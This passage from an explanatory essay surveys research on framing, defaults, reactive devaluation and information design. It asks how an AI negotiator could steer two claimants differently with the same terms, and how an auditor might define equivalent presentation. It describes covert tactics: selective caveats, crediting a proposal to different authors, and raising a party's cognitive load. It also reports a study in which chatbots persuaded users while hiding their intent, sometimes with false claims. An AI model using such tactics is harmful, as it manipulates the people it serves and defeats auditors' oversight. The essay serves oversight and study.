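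McKenzie, Leong and Sher (2020), in *Default sensitivity in attempts at social influence*, a reply printed in 2021, attributed the earlier result to the task materials. In one of the original tasks, participants played a chief executive advising a new employee who could take a job with higher pay or one with more holiday. They chose between two texts, each of which asked the employee to imagine already having one of the jobs, then described the advantage and drawback of switching to the other. Anyone who made the well-paid job the default therefore had to send a text that emphasised the extra holiday. When McKenzie and colleagues repeated this task, 38.6% of participants chose the better default. When they removed the extra text and asked only which job to assign as the default, 61.5% did.

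Simpler situations produced better results still. In one, students who preferred a certain restaurant chose between two text messages to a friend. Each message named a restaurant and invited the friend to suggest the other one instead. Of 146 students, 87.7% named the restaurant they wanted. In another, 77.8% of 167 students automatically enrolled others in the course order that the task told them to prefer. Most of the rest followed their own opinion about the right order.

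People seem to understand plain defaults, so a human negotiator who sent the two Friday letters could not easily claim ignorance. An AI system that has learned from this literature would have even less excuse. Still, a negotiator's defaults may be a poor guide to its aims. McKenzie and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald in which people set the best default 98% of the time when their interests matched the chooser's, but 56% of the time, close to random, when their interests conflicted.

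In the job experiment, many participants apparently cared more about describing the job they wanted to promote than about making it the default. When McKenzie and colleagues changed the text so that it described the default job, the share choosing the better default rose from 44.2% to 57.2%. A negotiator can combine defaults and emphasis without that conflict by making acceptance A's default and writing mostly about the benefits of accepting.

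### Crediting the proposal to an opponent

People tend to think less of a proposal when they believe their opponent made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. In *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002), Israeli Jews rated a real peace plan written by Israeli negotiators. Those who believed it came from the Palestinians rated the same text lower than those who believed it came from their own government.

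In an earlier American study, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked passers-by about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. When they credited the plan to President Reagan, 90% thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides equally. The figure was 80% when they credited it to a neutral source, unnamed policy analysts, and 44% when they credited it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Most of the drop came from naming the opponent, so a mediator who presents a plan as its own may avoid much of it.

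Some of this suspicion is reasonable. An opponent is unlikely to propose something that harms its own interests, and a long treaty can contain a disadvantage that a reader would miss. A cash settlement has less room for hidden disadvantages, but B could still reason that a company willing to offer 80 million probably fears losing more in court. A can draw the same inference only if A also knows that the figure came from the company.

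A proposal often has more than one author, so a negotiator can truthfully credit it to different people when speaking to different parties. Suppose a retired judge first suggested 80 million and the company then adopted the figure. The negotiator tells claimant A that a retired judge considers 80 million fair, and tells claimant B that the company is prepared to pay 80 million. The term sheet records who will pay, but usually not who proposed the figure. If the auditor can establish where the figure came from, it can check whether both claimants were told the full history.

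How strongly this would affect A and B is uncertain. The participants in both studies judged plans in a bitter national conflict, and their answers did not affect whether the plans were adopted. A claimant deciding about 80 million has more reason to study the offer itself, but also more reason to distrust the company.

### Emphasis in a bookshop run by chatbots

The best recent evidence on emphasis comes from a shopping experiment. In January and February 2026, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The participants believed they would receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, but did not tell most participants.

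Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One version of the chatbot listed a sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. Another had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A third had the same instructions, but its users received a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. The last had instructions to persuade people and hide that it was doing so.

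Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scores zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
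| Chatbot that persuaded | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuaded, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuaded and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would have produced about 20%, so the search page had no clear effect. Putting sponsored books first in a chat did little more than the search page, and the difference was not significant. The effect was large when the chatbot argued for particular books. All five models had similar effects.

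The warning and labels made little difference. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, and detection remained low even though labels beside the books identified the sponsored ones. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to what the chatbot said. The models' arguments were much the same with or without the labels, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A notice telling A and B that the company pays the negotiator might make just as little difference.

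Hiding the chatbot's intent removed about three fifths of the extra choices that open persuasion had gained over neutral descriptions, and roughly halved the detection score. Only 22.3% of people reported any bias when the chatbot persuaded openly, and 14.6% when it hid its intent. Those who did notice bias could usually name the right books.

People also didn't regret their choices much. Each could exchange the book for a dollar, and between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no significant differences between conditions. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the exchange again, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the conditions with persuasion. As in Anthropic's staff market, people's satisfaction was a poor indicator of whether they had been treated fairly.

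### How the chatbots favoured a book

Salvi and colleagues classified the chatbots' tactics in the transcripts and compared the descriptions of sponsored and other books within each conversation. The chatbots described nearly all the sponsored books in glowing language. They also tailored their case to the reader far more often for sponsored books, and used 67 more words on each. They described the other books flatly or attached caveats and warnings to them.

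Criticising the other books seems to have mattered more than praising the sponsored ones. Caveats about the other books best predicted that someone would choose a sponsored one, followed by flat descriptions of the others and then by tailoring. The chatbots chose these tactics themselves as each conversation developed, so the result is a correlation. Some readers may have prompted more caveats and also been easier to persuade. Glowing language was so common that the analysis was unlikely to detect its effect.

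When the chatbots hid their intent, the difference in length shrank to 29 words and the flat descriptions almost disappeared, but the caveats remained fairly common. Differences in tactics and language accounted for over 90% of the gap in results between open and hidden persuasion. The transcripts therefore held evidence that most participants had missed. Unlike an auditor, however, the researchers knew which books were sponsored and could compare the conversations with ones in which the chatbot had no reason to persuade.

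The experiment's results don't apply directly to the two claimants. The researchers chose which books to sponsor at random, so the sponsored books were no better than the rest on average, and the chatbot's behaviour must have caused the higher rates. But each reader was choosing among different books. The experiment is therefore evidence that a chatbot can steer people from one product to another, but it doesn't measure how differently two people respond to identical terms. The chatbots also went beyond truthful emphasis, embellishing their descriptions of many sponsored books and, in a few cases, making outright false claims. The stakes were also low, at an average of $7.40 a book.

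The nearest parallel is each claimant's choice between signing and holding out. To steer A towards signing, the negotiator could answer questions about the settlement warmly and at length, and attach a caveat to every sentence about going to court. With B, it could attach the caveats to the settlement instead. If the book results apply here, the caveats would matter more than the warmth. Each caveat would also be easy to defend on its own, because lawsuits and settlements both have real drawbacks.

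Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, controlled the facts more tightly. They had a language model explain recommended hotels and brands of instant coffee to 529 people, and checked the explanations for accuracy. Compared with leaving out a product's environmental record, stating it plainly improved people's opinion of the explanations but hardly changed what they chose. When the model put the same information in a persuasive frame, 69% chose a more sustainable option, and when it appealed to what other people do, 67% did. These results fit poorly with the corrected average of zero for nudges that only change information, and a single pair of experiments can't settle which is the better guide to how people would respond to a settlement letter.

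An appeal to what others do also adds a fact. That fact has little bearing on how good a hotel guest's room will be, but it can change the value of a claimant's choice. If the negotiator tells only B that A has signed, B learns that holding out would now mean fighting alone, which is a good reason to sign. An auditor who treated that sentence as mere emphasis would overlook the most valuable information in either letter.

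## How a negotiator could fit the presentation to each party

A comparison with an earlier settlement, a pre-ticked box or a well-placed caveat will change some claimants' decisions but not others'. A claimant who needs the money this month will sign whatever the letter says, and one who wants a day in court will refuse. To steer A and B to different decisions, the negotiator must predict how each would respond to each possible wording and search for one that serves a goal it already has.

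Meta has already trained a language model to write advertisements that more people click on, as described in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025). The model had 7 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. Some advertisers had tried several texts with the same picture and audience, so Meta could see which text in each pair drew more clicks. It used these pairs to train a scoring model, then trained the writing model to produce text that scored well. In a ten-week test with about 35,000 American advertisers in early 2024, those with the new model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those whose model had only learned to imitate good advertisements.

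A company could train a negotiator in the same way, using signatures instead of clicks. But each advertisement's score averaged the responses of thousands of viewers, so the model learned what works on average. To fit the presentation to each of two claimants, a negotiator would have to predict how each one would respond.

### Framing when the disclosed information is fixed

Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, built a mathematical model of a sender who wants a listener to act in a certain way. The listener doesn't know the state of the world, written ω, which might be whether a settlement is better than going to court. The model runs as follows:

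1. The sender chooses a framing, c, before learning ω. The framing therefore carries no information about the true state.
2. The framing gives the listener a starting belief, μ_c, which is a probability for each possible state. Which framing produces which belief is a fact about the listener that the sender can't change.
3. The sender learns ω, and a reporting rule, π, produces a report, s, with probability π(s | ω). The listener knows the rule.
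4. The listener updates the starting belief by Bayes' rule, so the new probability of each state is proportional to μ_c(ω) × π(s | ω).
5. The listener takes the action with the best expected result.

The listener may be irrational in the second step but is perfectly rational afterwards.

In one version of the model, the sender can choose the framing but not the reporting rule. Dütting and colleagues suggest that regulation might put a sender in this position. A disclosure rule roughly does, because it sets what the negotiator must reveal about the terms but lets the negotiator word the covering letter freely.

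The fit isn't perfect. In this model, framing changes only what the listener believes, so the model suits anchors better than gain-or-loss wording. A real negotiator may also know whether the deal is good before it writes, and a suspicious claimant could then learn something from its choice of words.

Suppose an independent assessor reports on the settlement, and the negotiator must pass the report on unchanged. The report is always favourable when the deal is good for the claimant, and favourable half the time when it is bad. A claimant accepts if the deal is good with a probability of at least one half. For a claimant with a starting belief of p, a favourable report raises the probability to

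p / (p + 0.5 × (1 − p))

The negotiator's letters leave A with a starting belief of 0.34 and B with one of 0.32.

| Claimant | Starting belief | Belief after a favourable report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0.34 / 0.67 = 0.507 | Accept |
| B | 0.32 | 0.32 / 0.66 = 0.485 | Refuse |

The two claimants' starting beliefs fall on either side of the threshold, which is exactly one third. An unfavourable report can only mean a bad deal, so both would refuse after seeing one. After a favourable report, one would accept and the other would refuse, although they have the same terms, the same report and starting beliefs that differ by only 0.02. An auditor who questioned them beforehand would struggle to detect that difference.

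The negotiator's payoff jumps at that threshold. If the true chance of a good deal is 0.33, the report is favourable 66.5% of the time. A claimant whose initial estimate of that chance is just above one third accepts that often, while one whose estimate is just below never accepts. Dütting and colleagues describe the same kind of jump with a prosecutor and a judge, where the prosecutor's payoff goes from 0 to 0.66. (Their text swaps "guilty" and "innocent" in the reporting rule, and the figures work only once they are swapped back.) They prove that such a jump exists for almost any payoffs, provided that at least one report can occur in every state. The earlier calculation from prospect theory had a similar jump, since the offer of 80 million fell between the lowest sums that A and B would take.

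The more informative the report is, the less the negotiator can influence a party's decision through framing. If the assessor approved only a tenth of bad deals, a favourable report would raise A's belief to 0.84 and B's to 0.82, and both would sign. To make B refuse, the negotiator would have to lower B's starting belief below 0.09, and few truthful letters could do that.

### Why computational hardness protects nobody here

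Dütting and colleagues proved that, with the reporting rule fixed, finding a near-best framing is NP-hard, even for a sender who can produce any starting belief. This means that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can always get as close to the best result as desired in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem and the precision.

The problem is easier when the sender chooses the framing and the reporting rule together, because the sender can then adjust the report to suit the belief. In the example, B would still trust a favourable report if the assessor approved up to 47% of bad deals, and A would if the assessor approved up to 51.5%. A negotiator that could set this rate separately for each claimant would get B to accept 64.5% of the time and A 67.5%. The sender's success now changes gradually with the starting belief instead of jumping,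 as Dütting and colleagues prove it does in general, so a small mistake about that belief does the sender little harm. They also found a way to get close to the best combination that is much faster than the worst case for framing alone, though still slow on large problems.

Disclosure therefore makes framing matter more. Moving a claimant from 0.32 to 0.34 gains three percentage points for a negotiator that controls the report and 66.5 for one that doesn't. This gives a negotiator under a disclosure rule a strong reason to work on its wording. It isn't an argument against disclosure, because the negotiator that controlled the report was getting most of the signatures anyway.

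The NP-hardness result concerns the worst case as the numbers of states, reports and actions grow, so it does not stop a negotiator from solving small problems. The claimants' problem has two of each, and a line of algebra solves it. Dütting and colleagues also point out that a sender with a limited list of framings can evaluate them one by one, so a negotiator with 500 draft letters needs 500 evaluations. The negotiator also does not need the best letter, or nearly the best, when any letter that leaves A above one third will do.

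The negotiator needs to know what A will believe after reading each draft. Near the threshold, a small error can lose A's signature, as when a letter meant to leave A's belief at 0.34 leaves it at 0.32. The negotiator could allow for such errors by aiming for 0.45, if any truthful letter moves A that far.

Dütting and colleagues tried the whole procedure on an invented clothing brand. One language model drafted slogans and product descriptions, another scored them for accuracy, and GPT-5.2 estimated what a fashion-conscious customer would believe after reading them. The drafting model then used the results to revise its text. For one real company's text, GPT-5.2's estimate came close to the average judgement of 55 people, though they too were judging as the imagined customer. GPT-5.2 also supplied the beliefs used to score the revised slogans, so the improvement was measured only on a simulated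 customer.

### Predicting one person's response

*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) came closer to what the negotiator needs. A chatbot talked with 1,648 people and then asked each of them to make one of six decisions. Three of the decisions tested framing, and the others tested status quo bias, the tendency to stay with the option described as the current one. Pilli and Nallur then asked language models to predict each person's choice, with and without the person's demographic details and the preceding chat. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 was right.

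| Decision | Text of the decision only | With demographics and chat |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue plan, worded as lives saved or lost | 52% | 60% |
| Restaurant, distance in miles or minutes | 47% | 48% |
| Bus or car, with or without an environmental appeal | 34% | 63% |
| Budget allocation | 72% | 72% |
| Investment | 28% | 76% |
| College job | 61% | 53% |

Random guessing would be right about half the time. Including the chat improved predictions for two of the decisions, but apparently not by revealing anything about the person, since accuracy barely changed when Pilli and Nallur replaced people's own replies with random text. This suggests that GPT-4.1 would have had trouble telling A from B, although they warn that someone could use such predictions to exploit individuals' biases. The replies may have revealed little because the chats were about matters such as taste in music. A negotiator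 learns far more from a claimant who mentions debts or a sick child.

The human half of the experiment may matter more to an auditor. Before the decision, some people answered easy yes-or-no questions, while others had to compare things like musicians' fees and remember the figures. The saved-or-lost wording had a standardized effect size of 0.21 after the easy chat and 0.73 after the demanding one. The environmental appeal also worked better on people with a heavier mental load, but status quo bias didn't change. A negotiator could therefore send A and B the same sentence and influence one of them more by giving that party a more demanding conversation beforehand.

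Models are better at predicting groups. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, simulated an experiment in which Americans read news-style frames and then gave their views on federal spending. With simple demographic profiles, one model's pattern of effects across frames and topics correlated with the human pattern at 0.85, though part of that match may simply reflect that news about crime affects views on crime. The model also exaggerated the effects, which averaged 0.64 standard deviations on the topic of the frame, compared with 0.10 among real people. A better method of simulation reduced the exaggeration but left the effects several times too large. A negotiator might use such a model to pick the strongest of several letters for a type of claimant, but it would greatly overestimate how many people would sign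 because of the letter.

A may still differ from the typical claimant of the same type. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave two models the profiles of 14,000 real people in 28 countries and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with those people's own. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the answers expected from people with the same profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the individual's actual answers.

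Adding personal detail has improved accuracy only slightly. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and tested the resulting "digital twins" in 19 new studies. The twins scored 74.8% for accuracy, compared with 74.6% for a model that had only demographic details, 73.4% for one that knew nothing about the person and 62.9% for random answers. Across people, the twins' answers correlated with the real ones at 0.20. Those baselines matter when interpreting other high accuracy figures in this field. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), for example, cites 71.7% for an earlier set of twins, which reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

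Other kinds of personal information have been little more useful. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), models that inferred personality from people's own writing mostly stayed close to the population average, though GPT-4 was a partial exception. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled experiments with 208,021 participants and found that details such as age, education and questionnaire scores made almost no difference to predictions of what an individual would do.

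A person's past choices look more promising. In *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, Aguiar (2026) hid people's choices in one area, such as risk, and had a model predict them from the same people's choices in other areas. The model beat a guess based on the median, and its advantage disappeared when Aguiar shuffled the visible choices between people, so the choices carried information about the individual. A negotiator regularly sees choices of this kind in counter-offers, concessions and the questions a party asks.

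### Accuracy and the power to tailor

Even a very accurate predictor might be unable to tailor the wording to each person. Suppose 40% of claimants would sign under any wording, 40% would refuse under any wording, and the other 20% would decide based on the wording. A model that identifies the first two groups perfectly and guesses at random for the rest is right 90% of the time, but its predictions don't help a negotiator choose a wording for the 20% who could be swayed. In Pilli and Nallur's experiment each person saw one wording, so nobody knows what that person would have done under the other.

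A negotiator in a long conversation can get round some of this by testing what works. It can mention the higher settlement in passing, see how B reacts, and then develop the comparison or drop it. The chatbots in the bookshop experiment influenced many people without starting from a profile of them. Small improvements in prediction also matter more when the negotiator deals with many people. If better prediction raises the share of claimants who get the more effective letter from 50% to 55%, it makes very little difference with two claimants, but with 10,000 it means 500 more of them get that letter.

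So far, AI systems have shown that they can search for wording that persuades a crowd, and sometimes identify which wording works best on a type of person, but not that they can reliably pick the wording that would change a particular person's decision. That a negotiator could do this is an assumption about future systems. Dütting and colleagues make a similar assumption in their theory, where the sender knows exactly what belief each framing will produce.

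It isn't clear that general progress will deliver this ability. Binz and colleagues found that training a raw language model to be an assistant makes it worse at predicting human behaviour, and that in one family of models this loss grew from generation to generation. Bang and colleagues queried GPT-6.1 Sol in October 2026 and found that it exaggerated the influence of party loyalty on people's opinions more than the two smaller models they tested. But raw models keep getting better at predicting people, and Centaur, a model trained specifically on human choices, improved even on kinds of experiment that were not in its training data. The assistants' weakness may therefore come more from what developers train them for than from a limit on what models can do.

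Even with perfect prediction, a negotiator could achieve only the effects that words can produce. In the clothing experiment, the best slogans scored below what an ideal customer belief would have allowed, because the models found no slogan that produced that belief. A superhuman negotiator might find better wordings than anyone has tried. It would also know which parties were close enough to their threshold for a small push to matter.

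### States and committees

Almost all the evidence on prediction comes from individuals answering for themselves, though researchers have also predicted the votes of political bodies. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a simulation of European Parliament votes that scored 0.793 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Party loyalty probably makes many of those votes easy to predict, and the score doesn't show how different wording of a proposal would have changed a vote. There is even less evidence about states. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares models' decisions with human ones in four geopolitical simulations, but the humans were students who played the countries and organisations in groups and chose from a fixed list of actions.

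A government could be harder to steer than a person. Lawyers, translators and officials summarise a letter in their own words before a minister sees it, and a comparison that impresses one member of a delegation may irritate another. But a negotiator can also study a government's long public record of what it has accepted and refused. And if the ministers all rely on one official's summary, the negotiator needs to predict only how that official will read the letter.

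## Choosing a definition of equivalent presentation

If claimant A asks when the money will arrive and claimant B asks whether it is taxable, an honest negotiator will send them different answers. An auditor who compares the two conversations needs a definition of equivalent presentation that allows for such differences but not for ones that favour a party. There are at least six candidates, and they conflict even on simple cases. Three versions of the settlement offer show where:

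- Different facts: the negotiator tells A only about the settlement at 50 million and B only about the one at 110 million.
- Different wording: both letters mention both settlements, but A's describes the offer of 80 million as 30 million above the lower one, and B's describes it as 30 million below the higher one.
- Different readers: both claimants receive the same letter, which mentions only the settlement at 50 million. A has a specialist lawyer who already knows about the other settlement, and B has no lawyer.

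### Identical wording

Under the strictest standard, two presentations are equivalent only if they use the same words in the same order. A computer can check this without any theory of how people respond to words. The standard suits documents that go to everyone, such as a timetable, and it prevents a negotiator from giving the parties different facts or wording. But it also rules out separate answers to questions about dates and tax, and it allows a letter that is identical for both parties but misleads only the claimant without a lawyer.

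States often negotiate in different languages, so the messages they receive cannot be identical, and even a faithful translation may change how the bargaining goes. *The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,320 games between AI models in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi, with the same rules and incentives in every language. In one type of game, a model proposed how to divide a fixed pool of units, and the other could accept the split or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Opening offers averaged 43 units in English and 38 in Punjabi. The models reached agreement in 93% of the English games, 87% of the Punjabi ones and 84% of the Gujarati ones.

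The English games lacked the sentence telling the models which language to use, and this may explain part of the difference between English and the other languages. It can't explain why opening offers were also lower in Punjabi than in Hindi and Gujarati. Final payoffs hardly depended on language, though. In a game about a sale price, the seller's gain did not differ significantly between languages. When models exchanged resources, they traded more in the three Indian languages than in English but ended up with similar payoffs.

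All the players were older AI models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Sinha and colleagues stress that the games are not evidence of how speakers of these languages bargain. But the games do suggest that an AI negotiator with the same instructions for two delegations could open with a worse offer to one of them because of that delegation's language.

A negotiator could give every party the same core document and let the conversations around it vary. This rule is sensible, but the auditor would still need another standard for the conversations, where the negotiator has the most room to influence the parties.

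### Logical equivalence

Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. The differently worded letters meet this standard, since a reader can work out either one from the other by subtraction. The letters with different facts don't, because a settlement at 50 million does not imply another at 110 million. An auditor who applies the standard can ignore harmless rewording and still notice that one claimant was never given a fact.

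Logical equivalence is too lenient about emphasis. Fisher (2020), in *Framing Effects and Context in Language Comprehension*, distinguishes equivalency framing, which rewords the same content, from emphasis framing, which directs attention to different aspects of a subject. For example, a speaker might present climate change as an environmental issue or as a social justice issue. Logical equivalence is a test for the first kind. Two letters that contain the same facts are logically equivalent even if one spends three pages on the certainty of payment and the other spends three pages on the rights a claimant gives up.

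Even word order can affect what people conclude. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave 597 American adults a short report about a study that found no difference between girls' and boys' maths results. One version said that girls do just as well as boys, and the other that boys do just as well as girls. Participants then had to choose which group was naturally more skilled. Most later said one of these sentences had influenced their answer. Of these participants, 51% chose boys after reading that girls do as well as boys, compared with 29% after reading the reverse. Among the rest, the figures were 77% and 35%.

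"Girls do as well as boys" implies that boys set the standard. Holmes and colleagues separately tested how well people picked up such implications, and those who were better at it were more likely to be swayed. In a second experiment, with groups with no reputation for being good or bad at maths, people who cited the sentences were no less affected than the others. Noticing the sentence seems to have helped only those who had a reason to reject what it implied. A negotiator could use the same construction by telling both claimants that B's claim is just as strong as A's.

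Logical equivalence is a good first test because it is easy to check and doesn't require anyone to guess what a reader might infer. It shouldn't be the only test, because a negotiator could adapt to it by favouring one party through wording and emphasis alone.

### What a listener learns from "75% lean"

People rate minced beef as tastier and less greasy when they read that it is "75% lean" than when they read that it is "25% fat". The two descriptions are logically equivalent, but Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing effects and rationality* that responding to them differently may not be the error psychologists long took it to be. Their reason is that speakers don't choose descriptions at random. A seller is more likely to mention leanness if the beef is leaner than usual, so the choice of words is evidence about how the beef compares with other beef.

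Their argument needs only a line of probability. Let C be a fact that matters to the listener, such as that the beef is leaner than usual. If speakers say "lean" more often when C is true than when it is false, then

P(C | "lean") > P(C | "fat")

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all beef is leaner than usual, and that sellers describe 80% of that half and 40% of the other half as "lean", and the rest as "fat". A buyer should then put the chance that the beef is leaner than usual at 67% (0.4 / 0.6) after hearing "lean" and 25% (0.1 / 0.4) after hearing "fat".

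Logically equivalent statements support the same conclusions, but a buyer also learns which statement the seller chose to make, and a seller's saying "75% lean" is not equivalent to the seller's saying "25% fat". Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage. They conclude that descriptions must be information equivalent before anyone can call it irrational to respond to them differently. Two descriptions are information equivalent if a listener can draw the same choice-relevant conclusions whichever one the speaker picks.

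Sher and McKenzie tested whether speakers choose in this way. In one experiment, people rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with five white sides and one black side, and others had the reverse. When black and white each came up three times, 83% described the result in terms of black if black was the rare colour, but only 36% did if black was the common one. In another experiment, participants read about a research team that was either brilliant or hopeless, with the same number of successes and failures in both cases. They were much more likely to report the team's success rate if the team was brilliant.

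Listeners pick up on these habits. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full cup of water and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other, which left the same amount in each. The researchers then asked them to place a "half-full" or a "half-empty" cup on a marked spot. People chose the cup that had started out full more often when asked for a half-empty one. Follow-up questionnaires showed that they had not guessed the experiment's purpose.

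In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) showed that such inferences are enough to change a judgement. Students rated a basketball player's value at 4.9 out of 10 when they read that he had made 40% of his shots, and 3.4 when they read that he had missed 60%. Another group read one of the two descriptions and estimated how many shots typical players make. Those who read "made" guessed 42%, and those who read "missed" guessed 49%. A third group all read the same description of the player, which gave both percentages, plus one person's guess about typical players. Their ratings averaged 5.5 when the guess came from someone who had read "made" and 4.5 when it came from someone who had read "missed".

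If the negotiator tells A that 80 million is more than a similar claimant received, A may conclude that the negotiator considers the offer good. B may conclude that the negotiator considers it poor. The differently worded letters would then fail this standard, although they are logically equivalent.

That application goes somewhat beyond the evidence. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, point out that researchers haven't established information leakage for choices between a sure outcome and a gamble, where one frame usually covers both options. It isn't obvious why a speaker who describes both as gains would be recommending the sure one. The claimants' letters differ a little because they frame only the offer. In a preliminary experiment, Sher and McKenzie let people word each option of the disease problem separately. Of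 those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble.

Information equivalence is also harder to check. Sher and McKenzie's reference entry *Framing Effects* explains that inspection is usually enough to establish logical equivalence, while information equivalence requires studying how speakers choose their words. The auditor would have to find out what claimants think a negotiator means by its wording.

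### Speakers with something to gain

In most of these experiments the listener had no reason to distrust the speaker. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, ran six experiments with 1,211 people in which they varied how much a listener could infer from the choice of frame. The framing effect weakened consistently when the speaker and listener were competitors, but only occasionally when the speaker appeared to have little freedom to choose the frame.

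In *Friend or Foe?*, a 2018 poster, Leong and McKenzie found a sharper change. In 73 pairs of students, a messenger chose one of two descriptions, and a guesser used it to try to infer a reference point. For the first 16 rounds, both scored when the guess was right. Messengers chose informative descriptions, and guessers drew the right kind of conclusion from them. For the next 16 rounds, the messenger scored only when the guess was wrong. Messengers' choices then stopped following the reference point, and guessers stopped drawing different conclusions from different descriptions. The competitive rounds always came second, so practice or boredom may have contributed to the change.

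This fits a computer model of evolving languages in *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language*. As the speaker's and listener's interests diverged, the simulated populations used fewer words, and when the conflict was severe they used one word for everything, which conveys nothing. Real speakers may be worse at withholding information. *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication* reports an experiment in which speakers hid one object from their partner and then described another that both could see. Partners could earn extra points by identifying the hidden object, and speakers were told not to help them. Yet a speaker who had hidden a large square was very likely to call the visible one "the small square", which revealed what was hidden.

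So a claimant who knows that the negotiator profits from a signature may discount its choice of words. But A and B may see the negotiator differently. If A takes it for a neutral mediator and B takes it for the company's agent, the same sentence can sound like a recommendation to A and a sales pitch to B. An auditor therefore can't establish information equivalence from the letters alone.

A skilled negotiator can also exploit the inference. A seller of unusually fatty beef can call it "75% lean" and let buyers draw the wrong conclusion. People whom Sher and McKenzie told to persuade someone to choose the sure programme tended to describe the outcomes as lives saved. The auditor therefore needs to work out what each party would reasonably conclude, and whether it is true. For example, A may conclude that claims like this usually settle for about 50 million, and B that they settle for about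 110 million, when the only two known settlements average 80 million.

### Equal effect

An auditor could ignore meaning and use the equal-effect standard, under which two presentations are equivalent if they would lead the parties to respond to the terms in the same way. This standard covers every device a negotiator might use, including tone, order and a ticked box, and the auditor doesn't have to know why the device works. If the letter giving the settlement as 50 million makes A sign and the letter giving it as 110 million makes B refuse, the letters are not equivalent.

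The standard fails when the parties want different things. If B enjoys a gamble and A doesn't, they may respond differently to identical letters that give all the facts. To get the same response from both, the negotiator would have to press B harder, which is the behaviour the auditor is trying to prevent. The standard also fails when the decision isn't close. If the offer were 150 million, both claimants would sign whatever the letters contained, so even heavily slanted letters would count as equivalent.

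Both problems have partial solutions. For the first, the auditor can ask how the same reader would respond to A's letter and to B's. B's taste for gambling then affects both responses and drops out of the comparison. For the second, the auditor can compare the lowest sums the reader would accept, which can differ even when the decisions don't. The two letters led to different sums in the earlier prospect theory calculation.

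If the definition holds the reader constant, identical letters always count as equivalent, so it misses the possibility that the same letter affects the claimant without a lawyer differently.

### Influence on someone with no settled preference

McKenzie and colleagues give a reason to doubt that unfair influence can always be defined as a push away from what a party truly wants. The usual theory of rational choice assumes that preferences are complete, so that for any two options a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If they are exactly indifferent, the slightest improvement to either option should make them prefer it. But real people often don't have preferences that precise. Someone may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact price at which it stops being worth buying.

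Suppose that B's values don't determine an exact value for holding out while A is undecided, only a range of 76 to 84 million. An offer of 80 million is then neither better nor worse than holding out, and raising it to 81 million doesn't change that. If B would sign after reading one letter and refuse after reading another, neither choice is a mistake.

McKenzie and colleagues call this value imprecision. Preferences can also be incomplete because a person's values conflict. B may want both to provide for a family now and to see the company in court, and have no rule for choosing between them. Either decision would be reasonable, and a letter can make the first aim more prominent by stressing secure payment, or the second by stressing accountability.

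Incomplete preferences have some experimental support. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, developed a method for identifying choices that broad classes of complete preferences can't explain. When people's choices departed from the standard theory, flexible models of complete preferences often couldn't account for them either. *Choices without preferences* (2025) extends the argument to the status quo, arguing that people with no preference between two options can reasonably stay with the one they have. On this view, a claimant who leaves a ticked box alone may not be making an error.

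If B has no true preference between signing and holding out, the auditor needs another baseline for measuring influence. A neutral letter is the natural candidate, but it is hard to write. For instance, mentioning both sides of a percentage is not clearly neutral. In the basketball experiment, people who read both "made 40%" and "missed 60%" gave higher ratings overall than people who read only one. Leong and colleagues also cite earlier work in which double descriptions led to relatively favourable judgements.

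The auditor can find unequal influence without a baseline. If similar readers sign more often after A's letter than after B's, the letters have different effects. But without a baseline, the auditor can't tell which letter is distorting the decision, and so can't say which claimant the negotiator pushed.

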